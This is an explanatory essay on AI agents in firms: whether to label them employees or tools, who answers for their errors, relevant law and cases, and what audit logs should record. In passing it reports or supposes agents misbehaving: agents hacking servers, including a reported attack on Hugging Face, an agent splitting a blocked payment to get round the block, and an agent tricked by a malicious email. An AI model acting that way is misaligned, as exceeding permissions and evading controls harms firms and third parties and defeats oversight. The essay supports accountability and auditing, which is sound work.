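The totals are equal, but under the AI employee label the firm needs 22 more second reviews for every 100 first reviews. This calculation assumes that the second reviewer works independently and is unaffected by the label. If she too catches only 30% because she thinks an AI employee wrote the document, the second total falls to 45. If she has no time and simply signs, the firm catches only what the first reviewer found, 30 errors instead of 37.

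So an increase in requests for a second review is a problem mainly at firms where nobody is available to do them properly. The software company studied by He, Agarwal and colleagues, where pull requests outgrew reviewers' capacity, would have been one of these firms.

### Sixteen, seventeen or eighteen per cent

Press reports of this research differ on its main figure. The March draft gives a 16% fall in "error catching", which is the drop in F1 (0.069) divided by the tool group's score (0.44). BCG's summary of the Harvard Business Review article by Kropp, Bedard and colleagues (2026), *Why You Shouldn’t Treat AI Agents Like Employees*, reports that managers found 18% fewer errors. HeadTopics gives 17%, from a version of the paper subtitled "Evidence on Delegation and Accountability". HRD describes a version published in July, subtitled "Evidence on Delegation and Oversight", and also gives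 about 16%.

Part of the confusion may come from mistaking F1 for recall, which is the share of errors found. In the March draft, recall fell by 19%, from 0.37 to 0.30. The researchers may also have revised their analysis between versions. The differences matter little given the margin of error, which allows for an effect that is very small or about twice the estimate.

More importantly, BCG's summary does not mention that the 18% fall occurred only at companies with agents on their charts. It attributes the figure to "a study of more than 1,200 managers", but that is the number who answered the survey, and the experiment found no drop among managers in general. A reader could easily conclude that the label weakens review everywhere.

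### When people hold the human more responsible

Another set of experiments seems to point the other way. In *AI-Induced Human Responsibility (AIHR) in AI-human teams*, Nyilasy, Bastian and colleagues (2026) ran four studies with 1,801 people in total. Participants imagined a team of two that processes bank loans. The team makes a harmful mistake, such as discriminating against applicants, and the story doesn't indicate which member caused it. The second member was a person for some participants and an AI system for others. Participants then rated from 0 to 100 how responsible the first member was. The first member was always human, and was the participant in some studies and someone else in others.

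| Study | Participants | What went wrong | Who is the human being rated? | With a human teammate | With an AI teammate |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 302 | Discrimination | Oneself | 41 | 48 |
| 2 | 602 | Irresponsible lending | Someone else | 51 | 66 |
| 2 | (same study) | A filing error | Someone else | 54 | 65 |
| 3 | 296 | Irresponsible lending | Oneself | 48 | 59 |
| 4 | 601 | Discrimination | Someone else | 55 | 64 |
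| 4 | (same study) | Discrimination | Oneself | 45 | 56 |

People assigned the human 7 to 14 points more responsibility when the teammate was an AI than when it was another human. They did this even when rating themselves, although people normally prefer to blame someone else. Nyilasy and colleagues had reason to expect the opposite, because people in earlier research readily blamed an algorithm for errors when they judged it on its own.

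The proposed explanation is that people see an AI system as confined by its instructions and safeguards, so the human seems to be the one who could have acted differently. In the second study, participants rated the AI as less autonomous, and this statistically accounted for the effect. The third and fourth studies tested two other explanations, that working with an AI threatens people's self-worth and that people think an AI lacks a mind, and supported neither.

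The effect recurs across the studies, but they all use the same imaginary bank, and Nyilasy and colleagues did not register them in advance. The scenarios also assume that nobody knows who made the mistake. A firm whose log records the agent and the person it acted for will often know this, at least roughly, and its staff may then judge differently.

Wiles and colleagues found that managers take less responsibility when they work with an AI employee than with an AI tool. Nyilasy and colleagues found that people assign more responsibility to a human with an AI teammate than to one with a human teammate. The findings are compatible because they make different comparisons. A person could feel most responsible for work she did with a tool, a little less for an AI employee's work, and least for a human colleague's.

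The average scores in Wiles and colleagues' experiment fall in that order. Managers kept 59 points of accountability for themselves with the tool, 58 with the AI employee and 56 with the human. These gaps are too small to show that the order is real. They are also much smaller than those in the bank stories, perhaps because the managers could also give points to their team and to the company's leadership. At companies that put agents on their organisation charts, however, managers kept about 57 points with the human, 51 with the tool and 42 with the AI employee. The 15-point gap between the human and the AI employee comes from a small group, but it runs in the opposite direction to Nyilasy and colleagues' result. That result may therefore not apply to the companies where the label seems to matter most.

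The two experiments also measured different outcomes. Wiles and colleagues measured how well managers checked documents and whom they held accountable for them, before anything had gone wrong. In the bank stories, the harm had already happened and nobody had a chance to check anything. The same manager might check the invoice agent's memo less carefully because she thinks of the agent as a colleague, and then, after a bad payment, find that other people hold her more responsible than if a human clerk had written the memo. Neither experiment addresses who has to answer for the loss under the firm's rules or the law.

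Evidence from other kinds of work is more limited. *AI as an Employee* (2024), a Peking University trial registered in July 2024, was designed to examine how AI affects managers' evaluation of creative work, which has no planted errors to count. In code review, people in the study by He, Agarwal and colleagues commented slightly more on pull requests labelled as AI-written. This gives little reason to think that the label makes reviewers less careful, but those pull requests also contained different code, so the label may not explain the difference.

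### An identity without a job title

Advice to firms differs more in wording than in content. Fuller (2026), in *Create an Onboarding Plan for AI Agents*, recommends treating agents more like employees, by which he means giving them defined roles, clear boundaries, explicit accountability and regular evaluation. He argues that this also makes people more willing to adopt them. Wiles and colleagues, who warn against assuming that the employee label is harmless, recommend naming a person accountable for each agent and setting minimum standards for reviewing important work. A firm can follow both sets of recommendations without calling the agent an employee. Kropp, one of Wiles's co-authors, told Fortune (2026) that the team does not advise companies to keep AI off their organisation charts, despite the title of the Harvard Business Review article.

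The label's effect on morale is also less certain than the press coverage suggests. Fortune reported 7% more concern among managers that AI would replace them, and 10% less trust in how their workplace would use it. The March draft does find that managers whose leaders call AI a teammate worry more about their jobs and trust their company less on AI, but this is a correlation in the survey, and anxious workplaces may differ in many ways. In the experiment, the label did not affect job worries. It did not make managers keener to adopt AI either, but about 89% of those who read about a tool were already keen, which left little room for an increase that would support Fuller's argument. The label did raise the share of managers comfortable with the idea of managing an AI employee, by 11 percentage points from a base of 58%.

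The experiment lacks the most useful comparison for choosing between tool and participant. It had no group who read that the draft came from an agent with its own account and a plain name such as invoice-agent, but no job title, boss or place on the organisation chart. It therefore gives some evidence that a human-sounding name and a place in the hierarchy together weaken review at companies where people take such things seriously, but none that a separate identity in the log does. A cautious firm can keep the separate identity, which it needs to trace payments, and leave out the other two. It can also word the approval screen so that the manager knows the decision is hers, for instance by putting "You are approving this payment" above the button instead of "Alex has completed this task". These experiments did not test such wording, but it would take little effort to add.

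A large firm could run its own test. If it already plants errors to measure its reviewers, it only has to randomly vary the name at the top of the agent's memos. It would need about 700 planted errors under each name to have an 80% chance of detecting a fall from 37% to 30% in the share of errors caught, and more if a few people did all the reviewing. At ten planted errors per working day, the test would take nearly seven months.

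## Who answers for the work

The director of the invoice firm wants somebody to explain why a supplier received $4,800 twice. She could ask the agent, which would reply politely and at length, but she could not give it a warning, dock its pay or dismiss it. Many people who write about managing AI conclude that the firm should therefore treat the agent as a tool. Their argument has four steps:

1. Anyone who is accountable for work must be able to answer for it and to bear sanctions if it goes wrong.
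2. An AI agent can do neither.
3. An AI agent therefore cannot be accountable for its work.
4. An organisation should therefore treat it as a tool.

GRC Report's *The “AI Employee” Is a Governance Failure Waiting to Happen*, written by someone who has worked in risk and compliance for more than 20 years, points out that an agent has no professional licence to lose, no assets a court could seize and no career to protect. Nobody can discipline it or question it under oath. On this view, an agent is still an application, however capable it becomes, and belongs in the software inventory.

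It is reasonable to accept that an agent is not accountable for its work. A language model will explain anything on request, and the agent's account of the duplicate payment might help an investigator. But the account may not describe what actually led to the payment, and the agent has no duty to give one. The firm can also switch the agent off or lower its spending limit, which looks a little like a punishment. This protects the firm's money, but it takes nothing from the agent that would compensate the firm or satisfy the director.

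### Why an unaccountable author can still need a reviewer

The last step of the argument does not follow. If a temp drafts twelve payment memos on her final afternoon and then moves abroad, where the firm cannot reach her, nobody can question or discipline her. Her manager still has to read the memos before the firm pays, and can still refuse the bad ones. It would be absurd to record the memos as the work of the clerk at the next desk just because he can still be held responsible.

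The argument's conclusion depends on a further premise, that only someone who can be sanctioned can be recorded as the author of work that other people review. The temp's memos show that this premise is false. Sanctions and review protect the firm in different ways. The prospect of a sanction may make a clerk careful before his work reaches the manager, and review catches some of the errors he still makes. The firm cannot rely on the prospect of a sanction to make an agent careful, so it has more reason to review the agent's work or to limit what the agent can do without review.

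The argument would also classify every integration and background workflow as a tool, because they cannot be sanctioned either. Yet nobody operates a bank feed, for example, or adopts each of its entries as their own work. The firm approved the feed as a connection, and somebody is accountable for that approval.

The argument does establish that every payment needs a person who answers for it, whoever or whatever prepared it. That is a serious objection to a firm that gives an agent a job title and considers the question of responsibility settled, but not to naming the agent as the author of a memo.

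### Blaming the machine and blaming the operator

Defenders of the tool view have a better reply, which is that people may not separate authorship from accountability, even if an agent may be able to have one without the other. Once the agent's name appears in the log beside a bad payment, "the agent made a mistake" sounds like a complete explanation, and people may move on before anyone asks why there was no check for duplicates. GRC Report quotes James O'Donnell of MIT Technology Review warning that agents could become "a convenient place to dump blame" for bad human decisions. The people who asked why Kevin had made a mistake, in the interview Krass describes, had already started to do this.

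P. F. Strawson's essay *Freedom and Resentment* (1962) helps explain what they got wrong. Strawson distinguishes two attitudes we can take towards someone. In the participant attitude, we treat him as a party to a human relationship, so we may resent what he did, feel grateful for it or forgive it. In the objective attitude, we see him as something to manage, treat or train. We usually take this attitude towards people who are not capable of ordinary relationships, but we sometimes take it towards others for relief from the strain of involvement.

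Being a "participant" in Strawson's sense involves much more than taking part in an office procedure. A manager can reject the invoice agent's memo, name the agent as the author and change its instructions, all with an objective attitude. She would be wrong to think that resenting or forgiving the agent had dealt with the matter. A human name may well encourage that mistake, which is another reason to call the agent invoice-agent instead of Alex.

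But people blamed computers long before anyone put one on an organisation chart. In *Accountability in a Computerized Society* (1996), Helen Nissenbaum lists using the computer as a scapegoat among four barriers to accountability. A bank employee who tells a customer that the computer got her balance wrong has a plausible excuse, because the computer did play a part in the error. The excuse diverts attention from whoever designed, installed or misused the system. It works even when nobody regards the computer as a colleague, so a firm cannot expect to prevent it by calling an AI agent a "tool".

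Calling the agent a tool may also shift blame onto a person who had little control. In *Moral Crumple Zones* (2019), Madeleine Clare Elish compares this person to the crumple zone of a car, which absorbs the force of a crash to protect the driver. She argues that in a highly automated system, the nearest human operator may absorb the blame, which protects the reputation of the technology. Her cases include the Three Mile Island nuclear accident and the crash of Air France Flight 447. In both, public attention concentrated on the operators' errors, although the design of the systems had also contributed.

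The clerk in the invoice firm could easily end up in this position if the firm treats the agent as a tool and records that he paid a supplier twice. People looking into an error are tempted to stop at the software if the firm calls the agent a participant, or at whoever was using it if the firm calls it a tool. A firm can guard against both by recording who answers for the agent separately from who or what made each payment, so that an inquiry can continue past the software or its user.

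### Is there a responsibility gap?

Some philosophers think there may be nobody to hold responsible for what certain machines do. Andreas Matthias argued this in *The Responsibility Gap* (2004) about machines that keep learning from experience while in use. We hold a person responsible for what a machine does only if she could foresee and control its behaviour. The maker of a learning machine did not fix its later behaviour, and the operator cannot predict it. Matthias concludes that in some cases neither can fairly bear the responsibility, which leaves a gap.

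Many of today's agents run on models that do not change while they work, so they do not learn in quite the way Matthias had in mind. His argument still applies to them, because what they do depends on emails and documents that nobody has seen in advance. The head of accounts could not have predicted that the agent would pay this particular invoice twice on that day.

Deborah Johnson replies to the gap thesis in *Technology with No Human Responsibility?* (2015). She argues that whether anyone is responsible for an artificial agent depends on the arrangements people make for responsibility, rather than on the complexity of the technology. People can decide not to release a machine unless somebody accepts responsibility for it.

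The invoice firm shows how this could work. Anyone there could have foreseen that an agent handling 400 invoices a day would eventually pay one twice, even if nobody could predict which one. Somebody chose to let the agent make payments under $5,000 without approval. That person controlled the decision and can explain why the limit was $5,000 and why there was no check for duplicates.

Johnson's reply works well for accountability, because people can accept accountability in advance. It works less well for blame. If the firm tested the agent well, set sensible limits and suffered a strange error anyway, perhaps nobody deserves blame, just as nobody may deserve it when a well-maintained lift breaks down. The firm still has to compensate anyone it has harmed. An organisation could also misuse Johnson's reply by simply putting a junior employee's name on a form, which would close the gap on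 paper but make that employee a crumple zone.

### Programs as instruments in law

Courts have dealt with part of this problem by refusing to treat software as a separate party. In American law, an "agent" is a person or company that acts for another, called the principal, under the principal's control. The *Restatement (Third) of Agency* (2006), an influential summary of the case law by the American Law Institute, comments that a computer program cannot be an agent or a principal in this sense. Programs are "instrumentalities of the persons who use them", and a malfunction, even one nobody anticipated, has the same legal consequences for the user as that of any other instrument.

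The rule is stricter for software than for employees. An employer is usually liable for harm employees do in the course of their work, but can sometimes avoid liability if an employee went off on their own business, which lawyers call a frolic. As Dickinson Wright's *It Wasn’t Me, It Was My AI Agent* (2026) observes, a company cannot use that defence for software, because the law treats the program as only the company's tool. Firms would gain the defence if courts treated agents as employees.

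A related rule covers contracts. The *Uniform Electronic Transactions Act* (1999), a model statute that nearly every American state has adopted, defines an "electronic agent" as a program or other automated means used to start or respond to a transaction without human review. Under section 14, two parties' electronic agents can form a contract even if nobody knew what they did or reviewed the terms. If the invoice agent accepts a supplier's offer of 500 more boxes of paper, the firm cannot escape the contract merely because no employee read the email.

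The official comments to the act call an electronic agent a tool of the person who employs it. But the act's drafters also foresaw programs that would act autonomously, not just automatically, and suggested that courts could interpret the definition accordingly. Judges therefore have some room to treat today's agents differently, although nothing in the text allows a firm to disclaim responsibility for what its agents do.

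*Moffatt v. Air Canada* (2024), decided by a small-claims tribunal in British Columbia, is the best-known case of a company trying to avoid responsibility for what its chatbot told a customer. After his grandmother died, Jake Moffatt asked the chatbot on the airline's website about bereavement fares. It told him he could buy a ticket at the normal price and claim the reduction within 90 days. The airline's policy, which the chatbot's answer linked to, did not allow claims after travel, and Air Canada refused to pay.

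Air Canada argued that it was not liable for information from its agents, servants or representatives, including a chatbot. The tribunal took this to mean that the chatbot was a separate legal entity responsible for its own actions, and called it "a remarkable submission". It held that the airline was responsible for everything on its website and had not taken reasonable care to make the chatbot accurate. It also held that Moffatt did not have to check one part of the site against another, and awarded him about C$650 in damages, plus interest and fees.

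A small-claims decision does not bind other courts, and Air Canada gave the tribunal little evidence or argument for its position. The case still shows that the separate-entity defence is weak when a company presents the software as its own. Employers might consider this when they give an agent a company email address. An article in the National Law Review raises the question of whether such an agent could commit a company to a particular period of leave by telling an employee she may take it. Moffatt was a customer, not an employee, so his case does not settle this question, but a firm would be unwise to rely on the difference.

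Under these rules software is an instrument, as the tool view holds, but the rules do not support that view's conclusion about procedure. A bank feed, an overnight payment process and an agent with its own directory entry are all instruments in this legal sense. A firm can record invoice-agent as the author of a memo and be just as liable to outsiders as if the clerk had typed it.

### When the vendor may answer too

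*Mobley v. Workday* could extend liability to the company that sells the recruitment software. Derek Mobley, a Black man over 40 with a disability, says that employers using Workday's system rejected him for more than 100 jobs. Financial Express' *‘Job application rejected at 1:30 AM’* recounts that he became suspicious when a rejection arrived in the middle of a weekend night. He sued Workday, but not the employers, in federal court in California in February 2023.

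In July 2024, Judge Rita Lin rejected the claim that Workday was an employment agency but allowed the plaintiff, Mobley, to argue that it was the employers' agent. According to his complaint, employers had handed Workday's software the traditional task of rejecting some applicants and recommending others. The alleged agent is Workday, a company that can pay damages, so the ruling is compatible with the Restatement's view that a program cannot be an agent.

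On 22 June 2026, in the latest ruling found in press and legal reports, Lin refused to dismiss most of the amended case. Black Enterprise's *Workday Loses Bid To Dismiss AI Hiring Bias Lawsuit* (2026) reports that key claims under California's employment law and the federal disability law can proceed, while a claim about Asian American applicants failed on procedural grounds. Workday had objected that many of the applicants and jobs were outside California. *The Class Action Weekly Wire*, from the law firm Duane Morris, explains that the plaintiffs responded by alleging that the screening and rejections came from Workday's operations in the state. The judge accepted this as sufficient for now, but she has not decided whether the software discriminates.

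Workday denies the claims. In ITPro's article *‘The claims in the suit are false’*, a spokesperson said that the company's tools do not make hiring decisions and that customers "maintain full control of their hiring process". This defence relies on the tool view and resembles SCHUFA's argument that only the bank decided on loans. Its success may depend on what employers did with the recommendations. An employer who read the applications of people the software ranked low has a much better claim to have made the decision than one who never opened them.

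### Hacking, intent and a bill in Congress

The rule that a program is its user's instrument works less well for crimes that require intent. The main federal law against hacking, the Computer Fraud and Abuse Act, generally applies to people who gain access to a computer intentionally and without authorization. If an agent breaks into another company's server because that was a quick way to finish its task, the firm that ran it may not have intended the break-in. This is close to Matthias's gap, because there is real damage but nobody had the state of mind that the law requires.

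After OpenAI's agents attacked Hugging Face in July, a nonprofit called Legal Advocates for Safe Science & Technology sued OpenAI under California's computer fraud and unfair competition laws. Dickinson Wright quotes the nonprofit's position that OpenAI cannot avoid the consequences "just by claiming that ‘an AI did it’". OpenAI is contesting the case.

Senators Josh Hawley and Chris Murphy announced the AI Agent Accountability Act on 1 October 2026, as Graham (2026) reported in *AI firms should be held liable for their models’ actions, lawmakers say*. The bill would replace the search for intent with questions that are easier to answer:

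| Who | When they would be liable |
|---|---|
| An operator, who runs the agent | If they knowingly run an agent that recklessly causes hacking damage or loss |
| A developer, who builds it | If they knew or had reason to know that it could hack, and did not put reasonable safeguards in place |

The bill would also let the US attorney general and the states' attorneys general sue to stop operators and developers from committing such offences, according to MeriTalk's *Hawley, Murphy Introduce Bipartisan Bill to Hold AI Agents Liable for Hacking*. The agents themselves would not be liable, despite the headline. Hawley regards them as products, and told a Senate hearing that "it's the people who made it who should be responsible" when a recklessly made product does serious damage.

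The bill had not become law when Dickinson Wright described it on 9 November. Krishnan (2026) reported in *Senators Press for Liability and Transparency After ‘Rogue AI’ Incident* that the hearing ended without agreement on next steps, and President Trump has repeatedly rejected further regulation of AI. Even if the bill passes, it will not help with the duplicate payment, which involved no hacking. It could matter to the invoice firm if the agent found a password in a supplier's email and used it to log in to that supplier's system.

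CBS News' *Consumers need protection from AI agents, lawmaker says* reports that Senator Mark Warner wants a federal registry of trusted agents, and wants agents to operate like fiduciaries, who must by law put a client's interests first. Nobody can sanction an agent for disloyalty, so in practice this duty would have to bind a company behind the agent.

Meanwhile, some sellers are using contracts to shift responsibility onto their customers. Dickinson Wright reports that one of the biggest AI developers, which it does not name there, has updated its commercial terms to make the business customer "solely responsible" if the AI makes a mistake. In 1996, Nissenbaum complained that software companies claimed ownership of their programs while disclaiming liability for them, and called this one of the barriers to accountability.

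Such a clause can prevent the invoice firm from recovering its loss from the seller, but it does not normally bind anyone who never agreed to it, such as a rejected job applicant or a company whose server the agent damaged. They can still sue the seller if the law gives them a claim. For an ordinary error like the duplicate payment, the invoice firm should expect to bear the cost itself.

### Inside the firm

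These rules all concern which company pays. They don't settle whom a director should hold responsible within her own company, and managers disagree about that. In October 2026 the Wharton School and the research firm GBK Collective published *The Adaptive Advantage* (Knowledge at Wharton, *2026 AI Adoption Report*, 2026). The study, led by Jeremy Korst, Stefano Puntoni and Prasanna Tambe, surveyed 1,416 leaders and more junior employees at large US companies (Business Wire, *Strong ROI for AI Nearly 3X More Common When Companies Measure Growth*, 2026).

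More than 1,000 business leaders took part, and one question was about who is responsible when AI makes a consequential error. Entrepreneur's *Who’s at Fault When AI Makes a Serious Mistake?* gives the answers:

| Who is responsible? | Approximate share |
|---|---|
| The employee who uses the agent | 25% |
| That employee's manager | 25% |
| The company's risk team | 25% |
| The AI vendor | 10% |
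| Unsure | 10% |

The split does not prove that three-quarters of them are wrong, because each answer is right for some errors and the question, at least as the press describes it, leaves out what went wrong. If the clerk told the agent to pay the wrong supplier, he should explain the error. If the manager opened a memo with an obvious duplicate and approved it, she should explain it. The risk team has to answer if it approved a $5,000 limit without testing the agent, and the vendor may owe the firm an explanation if it changed the model without giving the notice it had promised.

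It would be more worrying if people in the same firm gave different answers about the same error, because each could expect somebody else to be checking. The published figures do not show how often this happens. But according to Báo Hà Tĩnh's *AI gây sự cố, ai phải chịu trách nhiệm?*, Korst told Bloomberg that when he asked senior leaders about responsibility, they most often said they had not thought about it. In a related finding, 37% of the 775 leaders surveyed in several countries by the Conference Board, a business research group, said that ownership of leadership decisions about AI was inconsistent or unclear (Sugue, 2026, *AI adoption outpaces leadership change, report says*).

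Firms should settle who answers for work done with AI before something goes wrong. Leeron Walter of Teramind, which sells employee-monitoring software, described two such errors to Bloomberg. At a large US retailer, an employee used AI to automate customer emails, and a mistake in the instructions sent false refund and cancellation messages to more than 18,000 customers in under six hours. At an electronics company, a marketing employee's prompt put a flagship device on sale at 85% off for three hours, and more than 700 customers ordered it.

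The National Law Review article would hold the employee who deployed the agent for the task responsible. This rule is clear and discourages people from setting an agent to work and forgetting it. Donna Wilczek of Basware, a company that sells invoice software, disagrees. "Accountability follows ownership of the process, not proximity to the mistake," she told ITPro. In her view, an executive who approves an agent's role answers for that design, while an employee who reviews one exception answers only for the decision they could actually make.

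Wilczek's rule works better for both errors. The employees who wrote the faulty instructions should explain them, but somebody else let one person's instructions reach 18,000 customers, or change the price of a flagship product, without a test or a review. If the retailer had only disciplined its employee, the next employee could have made the same mistake.

### What a named owner has to be able to do

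The usual proposal is to name one person as each agent's owner. GRC Report recommends this, although its author insists that agents are tools. Wiles and colleagues, who object to labelling agents as employees, recommend it too. In PYMNTS's *The AI Hire Doesn’t Answer to Anyone*, Wiles says that the person who owns an agent will be held responsible if it does something wrong. Korn Ferry's *The New Excuse* reports that researchers strongly suggest giving each agent a named human manager. A firm can therefore adopt the proposal however it classifies its agents.

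An owner gives the director someone to ask about an error before she knows who caused it. The owner must find out what happened and explain it, even if the fault turns out to be the clerk's or the vendor's. The owner is not to blame for everything the agent does. If the manager approved a memo without reading it, she is still answerable for that.

A name alone achieves very little, however. ITPro's article states that the owner must have the authority to change the workflow or suspend it when there is evidence of a problem. An owner needs some further powers too, if her duty to explain is to be fair and useful:

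| The owner must be able to | If she cannot |
|---|---|
| stop the agent immediately | it goes on paying suppliers while she waits for the IT department |
| change its instructions, limits and permissions, or have them changed | she can only report the same fault again |
| see what it has done, and hear about changes to its model and tools | she learns about errors from suppliers |
| spend working time on it | she is the owner only in the register |
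| refuse to put it into use, or give up the role | she answers for risks that other people chose |

Stopping the agent is the most urgent of these. The retailer's system sent more than 3,000 false messages an hour, so an owner who stopped it after 20 minutes would have spared most of the customers. But in a July 2026 Harris Poll survey of chief information officers, 68% of those in the UK said it would take more than a day to detect and stop an agent that broke the rules, according to Wprost's *„AI-Agent sprawl”*. The software company Dataiku, which commissioned the survey, sells tools for managing AI, but even if the true share were half as large, it would be a serious problem. If a change to the model raised the invoice agent's error rate from 1% to 10%, each day's delay would mean 36 more bad payments.

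An owner may also need help with decisions outside her expertise. The head of accounts payable is a sensible owner for the invoice agent because she knows what a duplicate costs. But she may not be able to judge whether the agent's access token is safe, so somebody in IT should answer for that.

Ownership most easily becomes a formality when one person owns too many agents. If it takes two hours a week to check an agent's results and follow up its errors, someone who owns 30 agents needs 60 hours. A firm can copy an agent in a moment, but the owner gets no extra time to check the copies. A joint report by Accenture and Wharton makes this point in a phrase that Lichtenberg (2026) uses as the headline of his piece on the report, *‘Intelligence may be scalable, but accountability is not’*.

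The other common failure is to name someone senior who has no control over the agents. *Executivos de TI esperam responder por falhas de agentes de IA* (Estado de Minas, 2026) reports on a survey of 1,001 US IT executives that the software company Workato commissioned in May 2026. Three in four expected IT leaders to be held responsible if an agent broke company policy, exposed data or harmed a customer. Nearly a quarter thought they would have to resign or step aside after a serious public incident. Yet six in ten agreed that IT had not formally approved most of the agents in use at their organisation.

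Workato sells software for controlling agents, so it benefits if executives feel exposed in this way. The survey also records what executives expect, not what has happened to anyone. But if they are right, the crumple zone can also be at the top of a company. Unlike Elish's operators, who took the blame because they were nearest to the machine, these executives would take it because of their job titles, though neither group could have done much to prevent the failure.

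Daria Hvizdalova of the automation company Make offers a rule in ITPro's article: "If nobody's name is on it, it shouldn't be running." The rule is sound, but a firm can meet it with the wrong name. A register may automatically list whoever created the agent, even an intern, or keep the name of someone who has left. When an owner leaves or changes jobs, the firm should require a successor to accept the role within a few days, and suspend the agent if nobody does.

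A firm can test whether the named owners of its agents can answer for them by asking each owner, without warning, to suspend their agent. The invoice agent can safely stop for an hour, since few suppliers would notice. If the head of accounts payable can suspend it within two minutes and say which payments are waiting, she is in a position to answer for it. If she has to ask who has the password, or did not know she owned the agent, the firm should fix that before it holds her responsible for a duplicate payment.

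## Which records are kept, and what an auditor can test

The owner of the invoice agent can explain the $4,800 duplicate only if the firm kept the right records. Suppose an auditor asks about the payment six months later. The clerk no longer remembers the day, the manager has signed more than a hundred payment runs since, and the seller has replaced the model behind the agent. The firm has only the records its systems made at the time, and what they recorded depends largely on how the firm had classified the agent.

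### The duplicate payment in four sets of records

Most firms keep the records their existing procedures require. For example, they file a clerk's finished spreadsheet but not the formulas he tried first. If they do the same with the agent's work, the evidence that remains of the duplicate will depend on how they classify the agent.

| The firm treats the agent as | Records it normally keeps | What they show about the duplicate | What stays unanswered |
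|---|---|---|---|
| a tool | The user's finished work | A $4,800 payment under the clerk's name, with a memo attached | Did the clerk or the agent prepare it? Did he see the invoice? |
| an integration | The approval of the connection, and logs of access and traffic | The link sent a $4,800 payment instruction at 12:42, and the payment system accepted it | What led to the instruction? Did anyone ask for it? |
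| a background workflow | The approved configuration, and a log of each run | The run matched the invoice to its order and scheduled the payment, and no step compared it with earlier invoices | Did anyone look at this payment before it went to the bank? |
| a participant | Contributions, reviews, changes and refusals | The agent submitted the payment, and there is no review of it | What had the agent received, and which model and settings was it using? |

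The workflow's records explain the error best, because an investigator can read the configuration and see that it doesn't check for duplicates. The participant's records are better for showing whether the manager carried out a review. But a missing record shows that there was no review only if the system would have recorded one.

Refusals are easily lost when an agent is classed as a tool, because a clerk who spots a duplicate in a draft and closes the window leaves no record of it. If the manager had refused three duplicates from the same supplier the month before, a record of those refusals would show that somebody knew of the fault before the firm lost any money.

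The integration's logs are the least helpful for explaining what an agent did. NHI Mgmt Group's *What breaks when organisations audit AI agents like service accounts?* (2026), from a trade site on machine identities, warns against recording only the final command to another system without the prompts, tools and model outputs that led to it. An agent doing its job and one tricked by a malicious email can send identical payment instructions.

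### What a full record contains

To answer all the questions in the table, a firm needs nine fields for each consequential action.

| Field | What it contains | For the duplicate |
|---|---|---|
| Actor | Who or what acted | invoice-agent |
| Principal | The person or body it acted for | The clerk who started it |
| Instruction | What it had to do | Pay invoices that match an order |
| Inputs | What it received | The supplier's email, the invoice and the order |
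| Model version | The model, and the version of the firm's own settings | The versions in use that day |
| Action | What it did, and when | Scheduled $4,800 at 12:42 |
| Approval | The decision or rule that allowed the action | The standing permission for payments under $5,000 |
| Reviewer | Who examined this piece of work, and what they decided | Nobody |
| Outcome | What happened afterwards | The supplier was paid twice and returned the money in May |

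Records need separate fields for the approver and the reviewer. Many forms have a single box marked "approved by", and the manager's name would go there because she signed the run. Anyone reading the form later would assume she had examined the invoice.

The firm should fill in most of these fields before it sends the money. *Who Can Say No?* (Rosenbacke, Rosenbacke and colleagues, 2026) makes this point about decisions at AI laboratories. If somebody writes down an objection only after the decision, the record proves that people heard it but not that it could have changed the decision.

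Current guidance for accountants recommends keeping similar records. It comes from the Committee of Sponsoring Organizations of the Treadway Commission (COSO), a group of five accounting and auditing associations whose framework many American companies use to design their internal controls. COSO's *Achieving Effective Internal Control Over Generative AI* (2026) recommends keeping prompts, inputs, outputs, sources, model and configuration versions, and any confidence scores, in as much detail as the control requires. For matters of significant impact, it also recommends keeping the system's standing instructions, its parameters and a record of the plugins used. Deloitte's *COSO Releases Publication on Internal Controls Related to Generative AI* (2026) gives a shorter list: model and version, prompts, key inputs and outputs, and approvals. Neither list includes the person the agent acted for,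 so a firm that followed either one could have excellent records of the duplicate without knowing who had started the agent.

*Auditable Agents* (Nian, Yuan and colleagues, 2026) considers rules that software can check against a log, such as "this action needs prior approval". It proves that if a field the rule depends on is missing from every relevant entry, the result is "undecidable" rather than "complied" or "violated", however many entries there are. Suppose the invoice firm forbids people to approve payments they requested. If its log has no field for the requester, an auditor cannot tell from it whether anyone has broken that rule.

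Nian and colleagues derive five conditions for an audit from the five things that a complete finding must contain.

| Condition | The auditor's question | How the invoice firm could fail it |
|---|---|---|
| Action recoverability | What happened? | The log shows a payment but not which invoice it was for |
| Lifecycle coverage | In what context? | The log omits that the payment system had blocked the agent's first attempt |
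| Policy checkability | Did it follow the rules? | The log has no field for the requester |
| Responsibility attribution | Who or what was responsible? | The log names a sub-agent but not the agent that created it |
| Evidence integrity | Can I trust the record? | Anyone in IT can edit the log |

The second condition is easy to overlook. If the payment system blocks a $9,000 payment and the agent then makes two of $4,500, a log of successful payments contains only two ordinary entries. An auditor can't tell from them that the agent split a blocked payment unless the blocked attempt is also recorded.

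Nian and colleagues also claim that no agent system can be accountable without auditability. This is true if accountability means, as they define it, being able to determine whether the system complied and who was responsible. But a person's duty to answer for an outcome doesn't depend on auditability. If the log is lost, the head of accounts payable still has to answer for the duplicate, though she will answer poorly without the record.

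*A Three-Pillar Governance Framework for Safe and Trustworthy AI Agents* (Cheng, Cheng and Siu, 2026) would require at least four types of record: changes in the agent's state, its activities, its decisions and escalations, and its interactions with people. The paper's sample log comes from an agent that drafts emails. The agent writes a draft, names the model it used, creates a request for approval and waits. A person replies that the date of the event should be 31 October, and the agent calls the model again. A firm that kept only the finished email would have no record of the wrong date or of the person's correction.

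An auditor would also want to question how the sample triggers approval. A person had to approve the email once the agent had generated it, and a language model read the agent's progress records to decide whether the email had been generated. If the model misread them, it might never ask for the approval. Cheng and colleagues present the example as an illustration and did not test it in a working business.

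### Connecting the records with PROV

To explain a duplicate payment, an investigator has to connect two invoices, two payments, one order and several people. In 2013 the World Wide Web Consortium (W3C), a web standards body, published a vocabulary for such connections called PROV, short for provenance. It describes the history of anything in terms of entities, activities and agents.

An entity is a thing with a history, such as an invoice or a payment. An activity is something that happens over a period of time and uses or produces entities. An agent, in PROV, bears some responsibility for an activity or an entity. It can be a person, an organisation or a "software agent", which simply means running software, so a bank feed qualifies as easily as an AI agent does. A simplified PROV record of the second payment looks like this:

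```
entity(invoice-2)
entity(payment-2)
activity(prepare-payment)
agent(invoice-agent, SoftwareAgent)
agent(clerk, Person)

used(prepare-payment, invoice-2)
wasGeneratedBy(payment-2, prepare-payment)
wasAssociatedWith(prepare-payment, invoice-agent, payment-rules-v3)
actedOnBehalfOf(invoice-agent, clerk, prepare-payment)
```

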